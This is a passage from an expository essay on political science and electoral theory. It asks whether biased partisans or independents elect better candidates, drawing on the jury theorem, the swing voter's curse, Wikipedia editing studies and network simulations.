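Most of the experiments on honesty use a large gap, with one candidate who openly breaks a rule and another who doesn't. The violations in Graham and Svolik's experiment varied in gravity, though. Candidates lost 16.1 points for wanting to prosecute journalists who accuse the governor of misconduct without revealing their sources, 14.1 for ignoring court rulings, and 10.6 for supporting a redistricting plan worth two extra seats. A candidate's profession and years of experience, the details closest to ordinary ability, had effects roughly a tenth as large. Participants may have thought that a few more years in office make little difference, or they may have paid attention only to the most striking item in the description.

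Real misconduct often begins with steps that look harmless. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, found that Americans regard actions that prepare for a seizure of power as much less threatening than the seizure itself. Well-informed voters can help most here because they are more likely to know where such a step could lead. But small steps are also the easiest for partisans to excuse when their own side takes them. None of these experiments tests whether partisans recognise small differences more often than independents do.

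A race that is close in the polls may make partisans less fair. Clarke (2021), in *Partisan Cheating & Competing*, found that partisans who think an election is close tolerate cheating by their own side and judge the other side's cheating harshly. A close race gives all voters more reason to learn about the candidates, but partisans also have more reason to overlook what they learn about their own candidate.

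## What happens when partisan votes are added together

One voter's mistake does no harm if enough other people choose the better candidate. So partisans who often err individually could still elect the better candidate together, as long as their mistakes point in different directions. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority judges better than its members do, a result known as the jury theorem.

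The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is better. It assumes that voters decide independently and that each has the same chance of choosing the better option. If that chance is above one half, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly, and a correct decision becomes almost certain as the group grows. For instance, if each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority vote is right about 74% of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001. If the chance is below one half, adding voters has an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. When each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 10,001 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

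Voters don't have to be equally accurate for the majority in a large electorate to reliably pick the better candidate. Their average accuracy has to be clearly above one half, provided they still decide independently. However, the average has to exceed one half whichever candidate is better, and partisan electorates can fail this condition.

### Two opposed parties

Return to the model of bias and noise, and suppose that everyone belongs to one of two parties with equal and opposite biases. The quality gap, δ, is 0.5 and everyone's noise, σ, is 1. If the bias, b, is 2, then 99.4% of the better candidate's party vote for him, and 6.7% of the other party cross over to join them. If the bias is 1, the figures are 93.3% and 30.9%. Let s be the share of voters who belong to the worse candidate's party. In a large electorate, the better candidate wins if:

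(1 − s) × Φ((δ + b)/σ) + s × Φ((δ − b)/σ) > ½

This holds until s reaches about 69% when the bias is 1 and about 53% when it is 2. The table shows the better candidate's share of the vote.

| Size of the worse candidate's party | Better candidate's vote, b = 1 | Better candidate's vote, b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62.1% | 53.0% |
| 55% | 59.0% | 48.4% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 43.8% |
| 70% | 49.6% | 34.5% |

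When the parties are equal in size, even strongly biased partisans elect the better candidate. Loyal votes on one side cancel loyal votes on the other, so the few partisans who cross party lines decide the result. More of them cross to vote for the better candidate than to vote against him.

Partisans split evenly between parties can elect the better candidate more often than independents who are individually more accurate. A partisan with a bias of 2 is right 53% of the time, and a poorly informed independent (σ = 4) is right 55% of the time. But a hundred such partisans, split evenly, elect the better candidate about 96% of the time, compared with about 84% for a hundred independents. Most partisans' votes are predictable, so their total varies less by chance.

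This advantage depends on the parties being almost equal. Suppose one party has 55% of the voters and partisans have a bias of 2. That party then wins every large election, whether its candidate is better or worse. If each party is equally likely to have the better candidate, the electorate is right only half the time, even though its members are right 53% of the time on average. If partisans are more moderate, with a bias of 1, the same electorate is right every time.

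### Errors that everyone shares

Opposite biases cancel, but an error that pushes everyone the same way does not. Suppose that a false story about one candidate, or a recession that neither of them caused, shifts every voter's estimate by the same random amount, typically 0.5. In an evenly divided electorate with a quality gap of 0.5, the better candidate wins unless the shared error favours his opponent by more than the gap. He wins about 84% of the time, however many people vote. Shared errors do the most damage when the candidates are close. If the gap is half as large, the better candidate wins about 69% of the time.

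Copying has a similar effect. Suppose each voter would be right 55% of the time on her own, but some follow one commentator instead. When the commentator is wrong, the majority is wrong too if more than about 9% of voters follow him. Two commentators with equally large followings in opposite parties do much less harm, because when they disagree, their followers' votes cancel out and the other voters decide the result.

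Adding votes together helps partisans in the comparison with independents, because a partisan's typical error is loyalty to a party, and the other party's loyalists offset it. Independents may tend to make the same errors as each other. In the game by Huber, Hill and Lenz, for example, players gave too much weight to recent performance, and no opposing group gave it too little. If all the voters in an electorate of independents made that mistake, having more of them would not correct it.

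### Why uninformed voters may do best to abstain

When two parties are evenly matched and a few well-informed people would decide the election, an uninformed independent who votes risks overruling them. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that she may do better to abstain, even if voting is no burden to her and she prefers one candidate.

They imagine a vote on whether to replace the status quo with an alternative that is worth having only if it turns out to be cheap. A few voters know the cost, and everyone else thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be expensive. If the uninformed voters all make the obvious choice and vote for the status quo, one of their ballots can change the result only when the informed voters have backed the alternative. The informed voters do that only when it is cheap, so an uninformed ballot for the status quo matters only when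 it is wrong. But if all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, they would outvote the informed voters whenever it was expensive. By abstaining, they leave the decision to the voters who know the cost.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model, partisans support their own side whatever the facts are, while independents want whichever candidate is better. If one party is larger, just enough uninformed independents should vote for the smaller party to cancel the larger one's lead, and the rest should abstain. Those who vote may have to choose the candidate they think is probably worse.

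Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which the parties have 36% and 28% of the voters and the remaining 36% are independents. A winning margin of 5% then implies that about one independent in ten is informed. Uninformed independents making up 8% of the electorate vote for the smaller party, and another 24% abstain. The informed independents, who are less than 4% of the electorate, decide who wins. In a very large electorate that behaves like this, the winner is almost always the candidate who would have won if everyone had been fully informed, provided independents outnumber the larger party's lead.

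The model of bias and noise illustrates the same principle. Suppose that one party has 50% of the voters, the other has 40%, and both have a bias of 2. If the remaining 10% are poorly informed independents who vote for whichever candidate they think is better, the larger party wins even when its candidate is worse. If they ignore the candidates and all vote for the smaller party, the better candidate wins every time, with about 52% of the vote when the larger party's candidate is better and 53% when the smaller party's is. Independents can improve the result without judging the candidates, as long as they know which way the electorate leans and by how much.

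Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested whether people behave this way. Princeton students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student drew one ball, which had a one-in-four chance of revealing the answer and otherwise gave no information. Everyone earned 80 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for the first jar to represent partisans. When the jars were equally likely to have been chosen, students who had learned nothing from their draw behaved as follows.

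| Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted vote for jar 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |

These results are close to what the theory predicts. Even when the first jar was slightly more likely, 58% of the uninformed students voted for the second one to offset four computer votes. But the students knew exactly how many partisan votes they had to offset, whereas real independents can only guess. If too many of them voted for the smaller party, they would create a new bias in its favour.

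Real voters seem to consider how much others know. In *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, McMurray (2025) used ANES data from 19 presidential elections between 1948 and 2020. Interviewers had rated how informed each person seemed on a five-point scale, and a person one level higher was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. But among people with the same rating, those in states with better-informed voters were less likely to vote. A person would be about 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote if a tenth of the other voters in their state moved from the low ratings to the high ones.

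McMurray also found this among people who had already voted for president and only had to decide whether to vote for Congress too, so the effort of getting to the polls can't explain it. He infers that voters trust others to share their goals. But his main estimates combine partisans and independents, while the theory predicts this behaviour only among people who would change sides if they knew more.

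The reasoning behind the curse requires voters to consider the remote possibility that one ballot decides the election. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, reach a similar conclusion without this requirement. They assume that a winning party can do more of what it wants the larger its margin of victory. If the better party leads by 60 votes to 40, an extra vote for it raises its share by 0.4 points, while one for the other party lowers it by 0.6 points. A voter who chose at random would therefore do slightly more harm than good on average, so here too the least informed independents do best to abstain.

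If actual independents behave this way, surveys that test all of them underrate the ones who influence elections. Pure independents turn out less than partisans, as the 2008 figures showed, and those who stay home are probably the less informed ones. Under the theory, informed independents can decide an election between evenly matched parties even if no partisan ever changes sides. But when one party is much larger and independents are too few to offset its lead, the better candidate may need votes from partisans willing to cross over.

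### Partisans who pool their knowledge

The voters so far have judged alone, but partisans talk to one another, which could spread either knowledge or error. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans for numerical answers to politically charged factual questions, showed them the average answer of some other members of their own party, and let them revise. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, the exchange made people more accurate and brought the two parties' answers closer together, even though nobody saw answers from the other party.

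A group of like-minded people can improve in this way if the members furthest from the truth revise the most, because the accurate members then change little and the average moves toward them. Becker warned, however, that participants had a reason to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently. A partisan who repeats a rumour to her friends during a campaign usually has no such reason to be accurate.

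Even people who want only the truth don't always benefit from talking. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated such people and found that a common way of judging a source's reliability can drive a group apart, and more so in larger networks. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that whether influence helps depends on how people's first guesses are spread, not just on the network's structure. Bak-Coleman, Tokita and colleagues (2022), in *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, found that polarised groups sometimes gain from pooling their opinions and sometimes don't, depending on how each side expresses and responds to knowledge of the subject. Becker's result therefore shows that partisan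 groups can learn from one another, but not that they usually do.

Election forecasts are a more natural test, because the two candidates' supporters have opposite hopes and the result soon shows who was right. In *Forecasting Elections*, David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers found that asking people who they thought would win gave more accurate forecasts than asking how they would vote. People predicted the winner as if each had asked about 20 friends how they planned to vote.

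People tend to expect their own candidate to win, but Rothschild and Wolfers point out that this need not be wishful thinking, since people's friends often vote as they do. Forecasters can adjust for this tilt, and Rothschild and Wolfers made accurate forecasts even from samples that heavily overrepresented one side's supporters. Partisans' opinions can therefore contain useful information even when their hopes influence them. But friends' voting plans are direct evidence of who will win, and much weaker evidence of who would govern better. If a voter's friends all support the same candidate because they believe the same false story, their support will help her predict the election but mislead her about the candidates.

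### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Partisans of opposite sides can also work on the same text, where each can challenge what the other adds. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied this on Wikipedia. They estimated each editor's politics from how much she had written for articles on American conservatism and for articles on American liberalism. A survey gave modest support to this measure, which had a correlation of 0.35 with the party that 28 American editors said they belonged to.

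Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science into six grades of quality. Articles with more politically varied editors tended to have higher grades, after the researchers allowed for article length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors. Articles whose editors leaned left or right on average had lower grades.

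For political articles, a one-unit rise in variety multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19, but a full unit is the difference between editors who all agree and editors split equally between the two furthest extremes. The variety among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size would increase the odds by about 12% for political articles and about 3% for articles on social issues or science.

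Editors' discussion pages suggest why variety helps. The most varied third of teams discussed a range of subjects about 6% narrower than the least varied third did, but their vocabulary was about 23% more diverse. They also argued at greater length, were less abusive, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. Apparently, opponents focused on the disputed points and had to find wording and sources that both sides could accept.

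Shi and colleagues' study of Wikipedia is good evidence that committed opponents can produce something useful together under rules that make them answer each other. Voters have no such rules and never have to agree on a text, and elections add up their votes whether or not they have listened to one another. The researchers could not assign editors to articles, so good articles may attract a wider range of editors rather than result from one. Misha Teplitskiy told Nautilus in *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that a good article is readable, comprehensive and well sourced, which is not quite the same as being correct.

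### A simulation in which partisans mislead each other

Lee and Hsiao (2025), in *When Networks Mislead*, simulated partisans talking without such rules. They also make nearly all of the claim examined here, reporting that passionate partisans can outperform detached independents when two candidates are nearly equal, partly because partisans hear from more people.

The simulated electorate has 1,000 voters, about a third of them independents and the rest divided between two parties. Each voter has about six contacts on average, though a few have many more. Each candidate would bring everyone a benefit of 20 to 80 units. Voters begin with one to four private hints about each candidate's benefit, with a typical error of 40 units, and then exchange opinions for 500 rounds before they vote.

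Independents report what they believe, while partisans exaggerate by adding between 1 and 10 units to their own candidate's benefit and subtracting the same amount from the opponent's. Partisans trust members of their own party completely, trust independents half as much, and don't trust the other party at all. Independents trust only other independents.

In one run, candidate A was worth 77.9 units and candidate B 46.4. Independents' accuracy rose from 80% to nearly 90%. Supporters of B also improved for about 20 rounds, as pooling their hints removed noise. Their accuracy then fell to about 20%, and by then they were mostly exchanging exaggerations.

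Over 2,000 runs, the share of all voters who chose correctly was about 60% when the candidates were almost equal, 50% when they differed by 20 to 30 units, and 80% when they differed by more than 60. In Lee and Hsiao's comparison of different networks, the figures for the same basic set-up are 75 to 95%, so the dip at 20 to 30 units is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Partisans did better than independents when the candidates differed by less than about 15 units.

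Partisans' apparent advantage in judging close contests follows largely from how Lee and Hsiao define a correct vote. They add a private benefit of 1 to 10 units if a partisan's own side wins and subtract the same amount if it loses. If the benefit is 5, her party's candidate is the correct choice for her unless the opponent is more than 10 units better. Suppose partisans learned nothing and always voted for their party. By this definition, about 92% of them would be correct when the candidates differed by 5 units and 78% when they differed by 10. At 20 units, 50% would be correct, because no private benefit is large enough to justify voting for the worse candidate. The definition alone therefore gives partisans high scores in close contests and low scores at moderate gaps. If a correct vote is instead one for the candidate who is better for everyone, the simulation offers little evidence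 that partisans judge better.

Partisans' wider access to information is also an assumption. If the population is split evenly among two parties and independents, and each person has six contacts, a partisan listens to about four of them and an independent to about two. Real independents may well hear less about politics, but the simulation can't show that they do.

The paper's warning about communication also depends on how gullible the simulated voters are. They all know who belongs to which party, and partisans always exaggerate, yet no listener subtracts the exaggeration. Real newspaper readers seem more careful, since Knight and Chiang found that predictable endorsements hardly moved them. The simulated partisans also treat repeated claims as new evidence. Without independents to correct them, their estimates of a candidate's benefit drift toward 500 units or below −200, although the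 true figure can't exceed 80.

Still, some real partisans believe friendly exaggerations, and for them the simulation describes a plausible danger. Raising the share of independents in the simulation from a sixth to a half increased the average rate of correct voting from 55% to 75%. Putting independents in the positions with the most contacts also helped, while putting partisans there did harm. Independents may therefore be valuable as honest sources for others, as well as for their own votes.

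### When a group gains from its members' bias

Some models go further and find that bias in individuals can improve the group's decision. *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation* (Li and Hu, 2022) models an election with left-wing, centrist and right-wing groups of voters, none of which has a majority. The voters decide whether to keep a right-wing incumbent whose performance has been either good or bad. Each group has limited attention and chooses news that suits its needs. As in Calvert's theory, the most useful news for the left-wing and right-wing groups usually supports their own party but occasionally favors the other side.

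To illustrate one of the paper's examples with numbers, suppose that with balanced news, each outer group would judge the incumbent correctly 75% of the time. If the groups are very partisan, the right-wing group's news always supports him after a good performance and does so 60% of the time after a bad one. The left-wing group's news always opposes him after a bad performance and does so 60% of the time after a good one. Each group is now right only 70% of the time, but the two groups disagree, leaving the decision to the centrists, in 60% of cases instead of 37.5%.

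If the centrists are right 95% of the time, the electorate as a whole improves from 92% to 97%. If they are right only 60% of the time, it falls from 79% to 76%. With these numbers, partisanship helps only if centrists are right more than about 72% of the time.

The outer groups help because each makes only one kind of mistake. The right-wing group never rejects a good incumbent and the left-wing group never keeps a bad one, so they are right whenever they agree. Li and Hu warn that giving partisans more balanced news could therefore make elections work less well. But this result depends on well-informed people in the middle. Surveys suggest that few pure independents are well informed, though some of the consistent moderates whom Fowler and colleagues identified may be.

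In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), the philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor describe another way that bias can help. They simulate groups whose members try two options, share the results and gradually learn which is better. Members with confirmation bias tend to disregard results that conflict with what they already believe. Moderate bias often helps the group, but strong bias can harm it.

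Without any bias, a few unlucky results can persuade everyone in a group to abandon the better option, and then nobody tests it again and discovers the mistake. Stubborn members keep trying it, and their results can eventually persuade the others. A party's loyal supporters might similarly keep supporting a good policy after a bad start. The comparison is weaker for a single election, since voters can't try both candidates and compare the results. The model suggests that having some stubborn people can help a society learn over many years, but it doesn't suggest that a stubborn voter is more likely to choose the right candidate in a particular election.

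### How politicians respond

All these voters choose between candidates whose qualities don't depend on who is judging them, but real politicians adapt to their voters. Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argue in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) that voters' behaviour alone therefore can't show whether better judgement produces better government. In their models, better informed or more rational voters sometimes improve what politicians do and sometimes make it worse.

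Better information could leave voters worse off. Suppose a mayor's results depend on both her ability and her effort, and voters want to re-elect her only if she is able. If they can't observe her ability, they judge it by her results, so she has a reason to work hard. If they learn exactly how able she is, extra effort no longer affects their opinion, and she may stop making it. Voters would then choose abler mayors but get less work from each of them. If better selection raises the average mayor's results by one unit and the lost effort lowers them by two, the city is worse off by one unit.

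Better information can also have the opposite effect. In Li and Hu's model, only an able incumbent can improve her performance by working hard, and she does so only if good work raises her chance of re-election enough. An electorate that can tell good performance from bad therefore both selects better politicians and motivates them to work hard.

Partisan loyalty can weaken that motive. In the earlier example of a party with 55% of the voters and a bias of 2, its candidate wins even when he is somewhat worse than his opponent. He could neglect his work a little without losing his seat, and his opponent could improve a little without winning it. With a bias of 1, either change could change the result. Both candidates have more reason to perform well when more voters are willing to cross party lines, even if those voters never do.

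The economist Robin Hanson has also argued against praising informed voters. Such an argument has some force because of how politicians respond to voters. A voter who studies the candidates carefully may improve the choice between them without improving how the winner governs. This doesn't show that ignorance is better, since in other circumstances studying the candidates would make politicians work harder.
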